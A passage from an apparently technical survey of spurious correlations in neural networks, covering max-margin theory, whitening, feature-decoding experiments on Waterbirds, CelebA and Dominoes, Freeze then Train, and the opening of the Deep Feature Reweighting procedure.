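A classifier that mixes the two features has the same threshold of 96 minority training examples. With fewer, it misclassifies most new minority examples, although it fits all the ones in the training set. The result also depends on the scale of the spurious feature. If that feature were +1 or −1, the shortcut would require a larger weight norm than the core feature for any number of minority examples.

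The calculation assumes that the majority is so large that memorising any of it is not worthwhile. With 1,000 examples in total, a little memorisation of the majority is worthwhile, and the crossover moves from 96 to about 86. The calculation also assumes enough noise dimensions that memorising some examples has a negligible effect on the scores of the others. With 2,000 noise dimensions, memorising 100 examples typically shifts every other example's score by 0.45, which is not negligible next to a margin of 1.

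### Memorising as few examples as possible

The idea that memorisation has a price comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. A model is overparameterised when it is well beyond the size it needs to fit every training example. The researchers varied model size and weighted the training loss so that every group counted equally. (Without these weights, WGA was poor at every size.)

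On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the training images in its worst group and had a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 74.4% on test images. The widest networks fitted every training image, but their WGA was below 40%. The Waterbirds models were logistic regressions on random combinations of features from a pretrained network. Their WGA peaked at 73.4% with 90 combinations, and no model that fitted all the training data exceeded 57.6%. Average accuracy improved with model size on both datasets. The large models made no training errors on the smallest groups but had their highest test error there, which is consistent with memorisation.

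Weighting the groups stops working because the max-margin classifier depends on each example only through the requirement that its margin be at least one, and giving an example more weight in the loss doesn't change that requirement. Discarding majority examples does change the problem. In the worked example, the best spurious weight is exactly zero by symmetry when all groups are the same size. Consistent with this, a large network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on a balanced subset of CelebA reached a WGA of 84.9%, ten points higher than the best model trained with a weighted loss, although the subset contained only 3.4% of the images.

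Their theorem, unlike the worked example, assumes that the two features have the same scale but that the core feature is noisy. The core feature varies around the label with a variance of at least 1, so its sign is wrong at least 16% of the time. A classifier that relies on it must memorise a fixed fraction of the whole training set, while one that relies on the nearly noise-free spurious feature must memorise only the minority. With enough noise dimensions, the max-margin classifier gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, whereas a classifier trained with group weights and no noise dimensions can keep that error below a quarter.

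The theorem requires at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example and at least 100 minority examples, so the training set must have more than 200,000 examples. The ratio in Waterbirds is far lower, at about 19 to one. Simulations with 3,000 examples and a correlation strength of 90% show a milder version of the same pattern. The worst-group error of large models levelled off at around 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the groups were equal in size, or when noise replaced the spurious feature, increasing model size no longer made this error worse.

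### Geometric and statistical skews

On Waterbirds the bird determines the label, so noise in the core feature does not obviously explain why the network relies on the spurious one. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study why training fails even when the task is easy. They impose five conditions. A linear function of the core features predicts every label, and these features have the same distribution in training and testing. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, is independent of the core features given the label, and is a separate input to the model.

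The simplest such task has one core input and one spurious input, which makes four possible points, one for each group. The max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature in this task at any correlation strength below 100%. A positive spurious weight would lower the margin of the minority points, and the core weight would have to increase to compensate, because there is no noise the classifier could use to memorise those points. Any explanation of a network's reliance on the spurious feature must therefore involve something this task lacks.

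Nagarajan and colleagues found one candidate in how the norm of the weights grows. They sorted handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9 using a large set of random nonlinear features, and the max-margin classifier needed larger weights the more images it had to fit. Fitting the few minority images is then much cheaper than fitting all of them. The cheapest classifier uses the spurious feature for the majority and fits the minority with a small set of core weights. The researchers call this gap in cost a geometric skew. Let r be the norm of the weights that fit only the minority from core features, divided by the norm of those that fit everything. For a spurious feature of scale 1 they prove that its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies

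$$1 - 2\sqrt{r}\ \le\ w_s\ \le\ \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

With r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature then reduces the margin by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example that had a margin of 1. With r = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. For r between roughly 0.25 and 0.5, the bounds barely constrain the weight. The growth of the norm is an empirical finding from experiments on digits and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The researchers suspect that the norm grows because larger samples contain more of the hard examples, but they do not prove it.

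Unlike a geometric skew, a statistical skew affects only the speed of training. The four points are enough to show it. Let c be the margin from the core feature, s the margin that the spurious feature gives to majority examples, and p the correlation strength. With the exponential loss e^(−m), which resembles the logistic loss at large margins, the two pulls on the spurious weight balance, as they did in the linear example, when

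$$p\,e^{-(c+s)} = (1-p)\,e^{-(c-s)}, \qquad \text{that is,} \quad s = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At 95%, the spurious margin balances at 1.47 and stays there, while the core margin continues to grow, but only logarithmically with training time. If training starts from this balance with a core margin of zero, the core margin catches up after about 8 units of time, but takes about 5.7 million units to become ten times as large as the spurious margin. Until then, the network can still misclassify an example whose core feature is faint.

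Nagarajan and colleagues prove in their general theorem that, for any easy task without a geometric skew, the ratio of the spurious to the core contribution falls as 1/log t, where t is training time. Halving the ratio therefore requires squaring the training time. A stronger correlation makes the ratio larger at every t.

Ordinary data contain both skews, so isolating the effect of one on a neural network requires a constructed dataset. One experiment began with a control set containing two copies of every image, one with the spurious feature agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. The agreeing copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new constraint on the margins, so the geometry is unchanged. Even so, a fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both relied more on the spurious feature after training on the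 duplicated set than after training on the control set. For linear classifiers on easy tasks, the upper bounds imply that this reliance disappears when neither skew is present. No such guarantee exists for deep networks, or for tasks that break one of the five conditions.

### The argument for uniform margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that overparameterisation is not necessary either. Their data have the same form as the worked example, with a core feature equal to the label, a spurious feature of scale B, and random noise in the remaining dimensions. They prove that the max-margin classifier gives the spurious feature more influence than the core feature if the minority makes up less than a tenth of the data, the number of dimensions exceeds a multiple of the minority's size, and B is large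 enough. All three conditions can hold even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples. The proof constructs the same kind of low-norm classifier as above, whose noise weights are a sum over the minority examples. In d dimensions, this sum raises the minority's margins in proportion to d but disturbs the majority's only in proportion to √d.

The experiment trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples, with B = 10 and a correlation strength of 90%. After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was around 10⁻⁹. Accuracy was below 40% on test data with the correlation reversed. The model was right on about 90% of new majority examples and 30% of new minority ones.

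It is less clear that the max-margin bias explains this run. The theorem guarantees only that suitable constants exist. With about 100 minority examples and noise vectors of squared norm 298, a simple estimate of the squared weight norm required is 0.01 + 100 × 4/298 = 1.35 for the shortcut and 1 for the core feature. By that estimate, the model should eventually rely on the core feature, so it may still have been far from its limit after 50,000 passes. Slow convergence, as in the statistical skew, would produce the same failure.

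Puli and colleagues conclude that when the core feature is perfect, training should make all margins equal rather than maximise the smallest one. Using the spurious feature makes majority margins larger than minority margins, so requiring equal margins penalises its use. They prove that if the data have fewer dimensions than examples, a linear classifier with the same margin on every training example must use the core feature alone. The result requires a noiseless core feature. It also fails when there are more dimensions than examples, because many classifiers then give every example the same margin, including some that use the spurious feature and memorise.

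The researchers replace the logistic loss with losses that fall until the margin reaches a threshold and then rise, much as the spectral decoupling loss does. On several vision and language tasks, these losses matched or beat two-stage methods that require more computation, and they did not need labels for the spurious feature in the training data.

### Whitening as a test

The role of scale in these arguments has a general form, which Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive in a few lines. Centre the feature vectors and split their variation into perpendicular directions that are uncorrelated with each other (the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix). Let λ_k be the variance along direction k. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives new coordinates z_k with a variance of 1. This step is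 called whitening. A classifier with weight w_k on the original coordinate makes exactly the same predictions with weight v_k = √λ_k · w_k on the new one. Its cost is therefore

$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

A direction with larger variance needs a smaller weight to have the same influence on the score, so it adds less to the sum of squared weights. In the worked example, the spurious feature has a variance of 25. If we ignore the correlation between the two features, an influence that adds 1 to the sum through the core feature adds only 1/25 = 0.04 through the spurious one. A classifier with an explicit penalty on its squared weights has the same bias, because the penalty is based on the same sum.

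Whitening equalises the weight norm needed to use each direction, without changing the set of available linear classifiers. Holstege and colleagues show that the max-margin problem on whitened data is equivalent to minimising the sum of squared margins while keeping each margin at one or more. If equal margins are attainable, they are the solution, which connects whitening to the argument of Puli and colleagues.

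If a last layer uses the background because some directions need smaller weights than others, whitening should raise WGA without any group labels, since it removes that difference. It does so in simulated data with a spurious scale of 5, noise with a squared norm of about 400 and a correlation strength of 90%. The theorem for this setting covers the case of more noise dimensions than examples, and its formula gives the core feature a contribution of 0.97 to the margin and the spurious feature one of 0.02. When the number of dimensions is close to the number of examples, some noise directions have almost no measured variance, and whitening inflates them until the classifier can use them to memorise the training examples. The researchers therefore use an adjusted estimate of the variances.

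On real data, the researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT on MultiNLI. They then froze each network and fitted a linear probe, here a new logistic regression on the network's final vectors, using the training set. They penalized the probe's weights and, on the image datasets, weighted both classes equally. Whitening the vectors first raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and significantly on CelebA, but the change on MultiNLI was not significant. Rescaling each entry of the vector to unit variance, which leaves the correlations between entries in place, did worse on Waterbirds than no preprocessing and scored 23.6 points below whitening. To check the mechanism, they looked at which directions each probe used. The ordinary probe used the directions of largest variance, while the probe fitted after whitening used directions of much smaller variance.

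They then added whitening to methods that already correct for the spurious feature, including DFR and automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which gives held-out examples more weight the worse the original network did on them. Whitening improved both methods on Waterbirds and made no significant difference on the other two datasets. A third method, which deletes suspicious entries of the vector, lost 0.8 points of WGA on MultiNLI when whitening was added.

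Scarce data may partly explain the gain for DFR. In this version of Waterbirds, the validation set is as unbalanced as the training set and has only 13 waterbirds on land, so the balanced sample that DFR needs contains at most 52 images. The standard validation set splits each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, which would give about ten times as many waterbirds on land. With 52 images and 2,048 features, the last layer can easily memorise the sample, and the relative size of the weights that different directions need strongly affects which ones it uses.

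Holstege and colleagues point out that whitening treats simple features, meaning those with large variance, as spurious, though they need not be. They suggest that negation words in MultiNLI may not have large variance, and that a classifier may need them to judge whether one sentence follows from another. If a task's core feature has the largest variance, whitening would remove an advantage the classifier should keep.

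### How far training actually gets

Their probes were trained with a penalty until they converged, whereas the last layer of an ordinary network is usually trained without a penalty and stopped before it converges. Soudry and colleagues described convergence to the max-margin direction as very slow. Their worst-case bound on the remaining distance shrinks as log log t / log t, where t is the number of steps. Up to a constant factor, the bound is 0.28 after 1,000 steps and 0.24 after 10,000.

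Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, retrained last layers using SGD without a regularization penalty on held-out data from Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. They compared the direction of the weights with that of a max-margin classifier fitted to the same features. The two directions still differed after ten times the usual number of training steps. A group's smallest margin was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy.

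The max-margin results therefore describe a tendency of training, and the trained network may be far from the limit. Training longer would still not fix the problem, because the limit itself uses the spurious feature when the skew is geometric, and when the skew is only statistical, the limit is harmless but training cannot reach it in practice. The theory also can't predict the weights of a particular last layer, since they still reflect much of what the network learned in the first steps of training, when the gradient followed the correlation in the data.

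## Is the core feature missing from the network, or present and underweighted?

The theory of training explains why predictions come to depend on the spurious feature, but not whether the trained network has lost the core feature or gives it too little weight. To find out, researchers have measured how well features can be decoded from trained networks, and their results at first seemed to conflict. In 2020, decoding experiments showed networks losing features that predict the label. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues reported that standard training usually learns the core feature anyway, "contrary to recent findings".

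### Features that training suppresses

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used synthetic images to argue that features can be missing from a network. Each image shows one of ten shapes filled with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. They trained a ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older convolutional network, to name one of these three properties. They then measured how well a decoder could recover each property from an upper layer, using images in which the three were uncorrelated so that the decoder could not, for example, infer shape from colour.

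The baseline was the same network before training. Even with random weights, AlexNet's last convolutional layer carried a lot of information. Colour was perfectly decodable from it, shape was less decodable, and texture was the least decodable. Training the network to classify one property made that property more decodable, unless it was already perfectly decodable. It also made the other properties less decodable, though they stayed above chance.

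When two properties predicted the label equally well, as in the Dominoes images at a correlation strength of 100%, the network strongly represented only one of them. It favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. The other property was sometimes less decodable than in the untrained network, even though it predicted every label. The favoured property was always the one that had been easier to decode before training, so Hermann and Lampinen suggest inspecting the untrained network to forecast which features it will use, which takes little compute.

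A further experiment resembles Waterbirds more closely. One property, the core feature, determined the label, and a second matched it in 10% to 90% of the images (10% is chance with ten values). The core feature always became more decodable than in the untrained network. The decodability of the second property generally stayed level or declined, and rose slightly only at 90%.

The strongest evidence that the core feature can be missing comes from networks trained on lists of 32 binary numbers. Half of each list contained an easy feature that a single linear layer can compute, and the other half contained an XOR feature. The XOR feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the researchers varied the easy feature's agreement from 50% to 100%. A five-layer network trained on 256 examples relied more on the easy feature even when that feature agreed with the label only 80% of the time.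 The XOR feature could be reliably decoded only when the network used it for its predictions. A nonlinear decoder fitted to 2,048 examples recovered little more.

A decoder could still read a single number from the XOR half with about 80% accuracy. The network kept some information about the inputs but not their combination, so judged by decodability, the XOR feature is missing.

### Waterbirds without the background

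Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlation strengths. They started from ImageNet weights, which contribute much of the result. They tested each network on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a uniform grey background.

| Training data | WGA on original images | WGA on birds against grey |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 50% correlation | 91.9% | 94.7% |
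| Waterbirds, 95% correlation | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Waterbirds, 100% correlation | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds against grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the spurious correlation is 100%, the training set contains no minority images, and the network misclassifies most images in its worst group. With the background removed, it recognises birds almost as well as a network trained only on birds against grey. Information about the bird must therefore reach the last layer, at least when the image contains no landscape.

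However, the difference between the two columns reflects more than reliance on the background. The network in the last row could not have learned the correlation, yet it lost 20 points on the original images, so an unfamiliar, cluttered background evidently causes errors by itself. The grey images are also an easier test because they form only two groups instead of four.

The researchers then reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature. At 95% correlation, WGA was 77.4% on the original images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds. At 100%, the figures were 36.1% and 92.7%. The same pattern appears whichever feature determines the label. This complicates the view that networks fail on Waterbirds because the background is easier to learn, since they also relied on the bird when it was the spurious feature.

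A network's measured score for an image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which helps explain why removing the background works so well here. The toy score w_c c + w_s s has the same form, with one term for each feature. Removing the background roughly removes its term and leaves the bird's.

### Why decoding is the better test

Blanking out a feature does not always set its term to zero. In the Dominoes images, a black rectangle can replace the digit on top, but Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the network may treat the rectangle as evidence for a 1, because a handwritten 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

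If the blank gives s = −0.6 instead of 0, the toy network with w_c = 1 and w_s = 2 has a score of c − 1.2, which is negative for both values of c. The network then assigns every image to the same class and has a WGA of 0%, although its final vector encodes c without error. A decoder fitted to the final vectors of intact images with balanced groups would find c because, unlike blanking, decoding doesn't depend on how the old last layer handles unfamiliar inputs.

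For the Dominoes experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 from random weights, so pretraining played no part. They reserved 20% of the training data, with groups of equal size, to fit the decoder. At correlation strengths of 95% and 99%, the decoder's worst-group accuracy (WGA) almost matched that of a network trained and tested on the lower pictures alone, for digits, clothes and vehicles. At 100% correlation, the original network had a WGA of 0% in every version. The decoder still achieved a high WGA on 7 against 9 and on coat against dress, but not on car against truck.

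Decoding can also mislead, because a network can supply useful features for a task it never learned, as Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks do. Kirichenko and colleagues controlled for this by training networks on the top digits alone and decoding the lower picture from them. Baseline decoding accuracy was 92.5% for 7 against 9, 92.1% for coat against dress, and 61.4% for car against truck.

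When the spurious correlation was 95% or 99%, the networks trained on both pictures beat the baseline in all three versions. At 100%, only the network trained on 7 and 9 clearly did, with a decoded accuracy of about 99%. Decoded accuracy was also high for clothes, but a network never trained on coats or dresses did about as well, so this is not evidence that training taught the network anything about clothes. Decoding was poor only for vehicles, but at 100% there is no clear evidence that the network learned the core feature for either clothes or vehicles.

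A coloured-digit task allows a finer comparison. It has five classes, each a pair of digits, and five colours. The table gives the WGA that Kirichenko and colleagues measured before and after DFR. A network trained without any correlation between colour and class reached 94.5%.

| Correlation strength | Standard training | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
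| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

As the spurious correlation rises from 80% to 95%, the original WGA falls by 44 points and the retrained WGA by two, so almost all of the failure in this range is in the last layer. At 99.5% and above, a gap of 14 to 17 points remains after retraining, so the representation has deteriorated as well. Without a baseline from a network trained on colour alone, it is unclear how much of the remaining 77.3% comes from learning the digits.

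### How far the findings agree

Kirichenko and colleagues present a contradiction in their introduction, but the data support the milder position in their later discussion. There, they acknowledge that predictive features can disappear in constructed examples but argue that networks represent the core feature well in many practical ones.

Part of the apparent conflict arises because the papers use different baselines. Hermann and Lampinen call a feature suppressed when it is less decodable than before training, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues ask whether it is nearly as decodable as it would be after training without the spurious feature. A feature can be suppressed by Hermann and Lampinen's standard and still be decodable enough for a last layer to use.

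The two groups also agree where their experiments overlap. At perfect correlation, both found cases in which the harder feature was poorly represented. When one feature determined the label and the other only correlated with it, both found the determining feature well represented. The XOR result has no counterpart in Kirichenko and colleagues' work, where core features always determine the label. It combines a harder feature, noisy labels and very little data, so separating their effects takes more controlled experiments.

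### Difficulty and correlation under control

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built data in which both features have an adjustable difficulty. Every input is a list of numbers that are each +1 or −1. One set of positions determines the core feature, another determines the spurious feature, and the rest are noise. They write λ for the correlation strength, so λ = 0.5 means no correlation. (LaBonte and Muthukumar used the same letter for the minority share.)

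They used two families of functions. A parity function of degree d multiplies d of the numbers, so changing any one of them reverses the result. A staircase function is +1 if the sum

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_d$$

is at least zero, and −1 otherwise. A network can learn the staircase one term at a time, which makes it much easier than a parity of the same degree. The time needed grows exponentially with d for parities and polynomially for staircases. Raising d makes either function harder, so the experimenters could pair, for example, a spurious parity of degree 4 with a core parity of degree 10.

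The main experiments used a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons, trained on a stream of fresh examples. The network generally took longer to learn the core feature when the spurious feature was simpler, but even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. The correlation strength λ had little effect up to about 0.8, but training time rose steeply beyond that. Even at λ = 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

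Qiu and colleagues explain the delay with the shared error signal of the linear example. Suppose one part of the network has already learned the spurious feature, with the best margin it can give by itself, log(λ/(1 − λ)). The probability assigned to the wrong label is then 1 − λ on majority examples and λ on minority examples. Weighted by the sizes of these groups, the total error signal is

$$\lambda(1-\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\lambda = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

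compared with 1/2 when there is no correlation. The gradient for the core feature is therefore 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would otherwise be. At λ = 0.95 this factor is 0.19, which agrees with the drop to a fifth in the linear example.

The same loss function also explains why the spurious feature persists after the network has learned the core one. If the core feature contributes a margin γ_c and the spurious feature a margin γ_s, the loss is

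$$-\lambda\log\sigma(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)-(1-\lambda)\log\sigma(\gamma_c-\gamma_s)$$

For any finite γ_c, the best γ_s is positive. The formula from Qiu and colleagues implies that as γ_c grows without limit, the best γ_s approaches ½ log(λ/(1 − λ)), the balance point of the statistical skew. They write that it tends to zero, but only its share of the total margin does.

| λ | Core gradient relative to no correlation | Best spurious margin before the core is learned | Best spurious margin once the core margin is large |
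|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 4.60 | 2.30 |

In the experiments, the spurious feature stayed decodable at high λ throughout extended training, even with a penalty on the weights. At λ around 0.6, it faded as the network learned the core feature. The factor in the second column declines smoothly, so it alone does not explain the sudden rise in training time above 0.8. The researchers suspect that above some correlation strength, the spurious feature has the larger gradient from the start, and that the neurons that have learned it are then hard to redirect by gradient descent.

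In the Boolean tasks, almost all neurons that started with the spurious feature kept to it, while others later developed large weights on the core positions. Because the two groups are largely separate, retraining the last layer on balanced data can lower the weights on the spurious group to near zero while keeping some weight on the core group. In the parity task, retraining reduced the mean last-layer weight from 0.97 to 0.01 on spurious neurons and from 1.53 to 0.57 on core neurons. This is the clearest evidence that a core feature can be present but underweighted.

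The evidence for separate neurons in image networks is weaker. Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer once for each feature and counted the entries of the final vector with large weights. On Waterbirds they found 135 entries for the bird and 72 for the background. The two sets shared 6 entries on Waterbirds, 5 on Dominoes and 12 on CelebA. Sets of the same sizes, drawn at random from the 2,048 entries of a ResNet-50, would share about 5, 3 and 10. The overlap may therefore be small because each classifier used few entries, not because the network tends to keep the features apart. A last layer can still separate the features. On all three datasets, the classifier for the core feature lost less than three points of accuracy when the researchers removed the shared entries.

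### When the data run out

With a limited training set, the delay can become permanent. Qiu and colleagues repeated the parity experiments with 20,000 and 40,000 fixed examples. Many runs ended with a poor fit to the core function, and the outcome depended heavily on the random initial weights. Stronger spurious correlations also lowered final performance. A likely reason is that the network memorises its few minority examples, which it cannot do when the examples are always new.

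Two harder datasets show how much of the damage is in the representation and how much is in the last layer. One pairs a spurious staircase of degree 10 with a core staircase of degree 14, using 60,000 examples and λ = 0.9. The other is a version of Dominoes with λ = 0.95, where the core feature is cat versus dog and the spurious feature is car versus truck. The researchers report correlations with the core feature on balanced data, and the table converts these to average accuracy.

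| Dataset | Trained without the correlation | Trained with it | Last layer then retrained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard staircase | 88% | 78% | 81% |
| Hard Dominoes | 85% | 69% | 78% |

Retraining the last layer recovers about 30% of the lost accuracy on the staircase and 54% on Dominoes. The unrecovered share is a rough estimate of the damage to the representation, though some of it may come from an imperfect decoder. In both cases, the network represents the core feature poorly and also underweights it. The spurious features in these tasks are themselves hard to learn, so the representation can suffer even when the shortcut is not trivial.

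### A noisy core feature

In all the image experiments so far, the core feature determines the label exactly. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) argue in *Freeze then Train* that successful decoding depends on this. They use the term "non-realizable noise" for randomness that no predictor can remove. Core noise is the randomness left in the label once the core feature is known, such as annotation errors. Spurious noise is the randomness left in the spurious feature once the label is known. Standard Waterbirds has 0% core noise and 5% spurious noise.

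Their model is a regression. Let u be the part of the label that the core feature determines. The label is y = u + ε_c, where ε_c is the core noise with variance η_c². In training, the spurious feature is v = y + ε_s, where ε_s has variance η_s². In testing it is only ε_s, so it contains nothing about the label. The best predictor on the training distribution mixes the two features:

$$\alpha u + (1-\alpha)v, \qquad \alpha=\frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2}$$

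The noisier feature gets the smaller share. Suppose that the final vector has this mixture as its only entry. In testing the entry equals αu + (1 − α)ε_s, and a retrained last layer can only rescale it. Dividing by α recovers u, but it amplifies the spurious noise as well:

$$u+\frac{\eta_c^2}{\eta_s^2}\,\varepsilon_s$$

With η_c² = 1 and η_s² = 4, the added squared error is 0.25, a quarter of the unavoidable error of 1. With the two variances swapped, the added error is 16, four times the unavoidable error of 4. (If the core signal is weak, a smaller rescaling does somewhat better.)

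The theorems of Ye and colleagues extend this to a two-layer linear network with many features, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps on unlimited data. If the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the squared error after retraining is at most

$$\left(1+\frac{\eta_c^2}{\eta_s^2}\right)\times \text{the lowest possible error}$$

plus a term that shrinks as 1/t with training time t. If the core noise is larger, the error stays above the optimum by an amount that grows with the same ratio, multiplied by a factor that depends on the learned weights. More data and longer training do not help, because the mixture is the best solution to the training problem.

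To test this on images, the researchers flipped labels at random and compared the decoded accuracy of a pretrained network before and after standard training. They fitted the decoders to noisy held-out labels but scored them on clean ones. On Dominoes, training raised accuracy by 6.7 points when the core noise was smaller than the spurious noise. As the balance reversed, this gain became a loss of up to 12 points.

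In the Waterbirds experiment, the spurious noise stayed at 5% while the core noise varied. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) after retraining the last layer. The groups here are the two defined by background alone, so the numbers are not comparable with the usual four-group WGA.

| Core noise | Standard training | 25% of features frozen | 50% of features frozen | Pretrained features only |
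|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 93.2% |
| 2% | 93.6% | 93.6% | 94.3% | 92.9% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| 8% | 88.5% | 92.7% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% | 93.1% |

Standard training improves on the pretrained features when core noise is at most 4% and makes them worse from 6%, which fits a threshold at 5%. On a version of CelebA with images removed to set spurious noise at 6%, the gain from training fell from 2.5 points without core noise to 0.5 points at 10% core noise, but never became negative. The theory therefore predicts the decline on CelebA but not the point at which training starts to make the features worse.

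The middle columns show their remedy, Freeze then Train (FTT). It first applies principal component analysis to the pretrained network's features to find the directions of largest variation. These directions make up a chosen fraction of the final feature vector and stay frozen during training. A second copy of the network then learns the remaining features by standard training, and finally FTT refits the last layer. Label noise cannot displace the frozen features because principal component analysis doesn't use labels. In the linear model, FTT approaches the lowest possible error under nearly all noise levels if it freezes enough directions.

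On Waterbirds with 10% core noise, the pretrained features alone do as well as FTT with half its features frozen, so FTT mainly keeps training from destroying useful pretrained features. FTT depends on a pretrained network that already encodes the core feature, and it doubles the size of the model. Averaged over the noise levels, it raised WGA by 1.7 points on Waterbirds, 0.3 on CelebA and 4.1 on Dominoes.

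The noise condition does not explain Hermann and Lampinen's XOR result. Their XOR feature was wrong 10% of the time and their easy feature 20% of the time, yet the network still favored the easy one. The model of Ye and colleagues does not cover this case, because both of its features are linear and equally easy to compute. Low core noise therefore protects the representation only if the core feature is not too much harder to learn than the spurious one.

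### Lost on the way to the last layer

A feature missing from the final vector can still be present elsewhere in the network. Hermann and Lampinen found that in AlexNet, features the task did not require were easiest to decode from the last convolutional layer and became harder to decode in the fully connected layers after it. To use features from earlier layers, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) propose All-Layer Deep Feature Reweighting in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. The method collects features from every layer, selects those that appear unbiased, and fits a new classifier to them. The paper reports significant gains in WGA on several standard benchmarks.

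Such a gain suggests that earlier layers contain usable information that doesn't reach the last layer, or reaches it only in a nonlinear form. In that case, a decoder on the final vector underestimates how much the whole network encodes about the core feature.

*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) attributes a similar loss to the step where image networks such as ResNet-50 average each feature over all positions in the image. It argues that this averaging mixes the bird and the background within single entries of the final vector. The new last layer must then either keep such an entry, including its spurious part, or lose the core information in it. The paper proposes replacing the average with weights on the positions, learned after the original training, so that the classifier can select the bird before the features are mixed.

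A linear classifier can sometimes separate mixed features. If one entry contains c + s and another contains s, subtracting the second from the first gives c. This becomes a problem when no other entry supplies the s to subtract, or when the subtraction amplifies noise, as in the regression of Ye and colleagues. Mixed entries are also consistent with the small overlaps that Qiu and colleagues counted, because their count covers the entries that two classifiers relied on. A classifier can rely on relatively clean entries while many others remain mixed.

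On medical images, it can be unclear whether the core feature is missing or underweighted. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reproduced DFR on ISIC, a collection of skin images. WGA improved, but the retrained classifier still used spurious features. The paper could not determine whether logistic regression had selected the wrong entries of the feature vector or standard training had learned too little about the lesions.

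### When the core signal survives

The strength of the spurious correlation affects how well the core feature can be decoded mainly when it is close to 100%. The core feature remained almost fully decodable at 95% on the coloured digits and at 99% on Dominoes, even though the original classifiers' worst-group accuracy (WGA) was much lower. At 100%, the training labels don't distinguish the core feature from the spurious one, so any core-feature information the decoder finds may be a by-product of learning something else.

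The number of minority examples may be more informative than their share. The car-and-truck version of Dominoes had a correlation strength of 99%. If it used all 10,000 car and truck photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set, about 80 minority images remained after the researchers set aside a fifth of the data. These were enough for near-optimal decoding. The cat-and-dog version had a larger minority share, 5%, yet retraining recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Cats and dogs are harder to tell apart than cars and trucks, so no fixed number of minority examples guarantees that a network learns the core feature.

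The gap in complexity matters most when data are scarce. With unlimited examples, a simpler spurious feature delays the core feature but the network eventually learns both, whereas with a fixed training set it may fit every example before it learns the core feature. Noise is different because more examples do not remove it. When the core feature predicts the training labels less reliably than the spurious one, favouring the spurious feature solves the training problem better, and the representation can become worse than it was before training.

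Standard Waterbirds is favourable in two of these respects, because its core feature is noiseless and its correlation strength is below 100%. But the dataset is small, and a network trained on it from random weights reached a WGA of only 53.9% even after Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer.

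## What does retraining the last layer do, and how much does it help?

If a classifier fails on minority groups but its final vector encodes the core feature, replacing the last-layer weights is enough to fix it. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) does this by retraining the last layer on balanced data.

In the toy version of Waterbirds, suppose standard training gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of 3. A waterbird on land has the features (+1, −1), so its score is 1 − 3 = −2 and the classifier calls it a landbird. Retraining on balanced data might change the weights to 2 and 0.2. The image's features stay the same, but its score is now 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, so the classifier correctly calls it a waterbird. A waterbird on water scores 4 before retraining and 2.2 afterwards, so the classifier still gets it right but is less confident.

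The spurious weight shrinks because the spurious feature points to the wrong label in half of the balanced examples. With the old weights, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.02 on majority examples and 0.88 on minority examples. The pull on the spurious weight is about −0.03 in data with 95% correlation strength and −0.43 in balanced data. In balanced data, the pull reaches zero only when the weight does, although chance patterns in a small sample can leave the weight at a value such as 0.2.

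### The procedure

Kirichenko and colleagues carry out DFR in six steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
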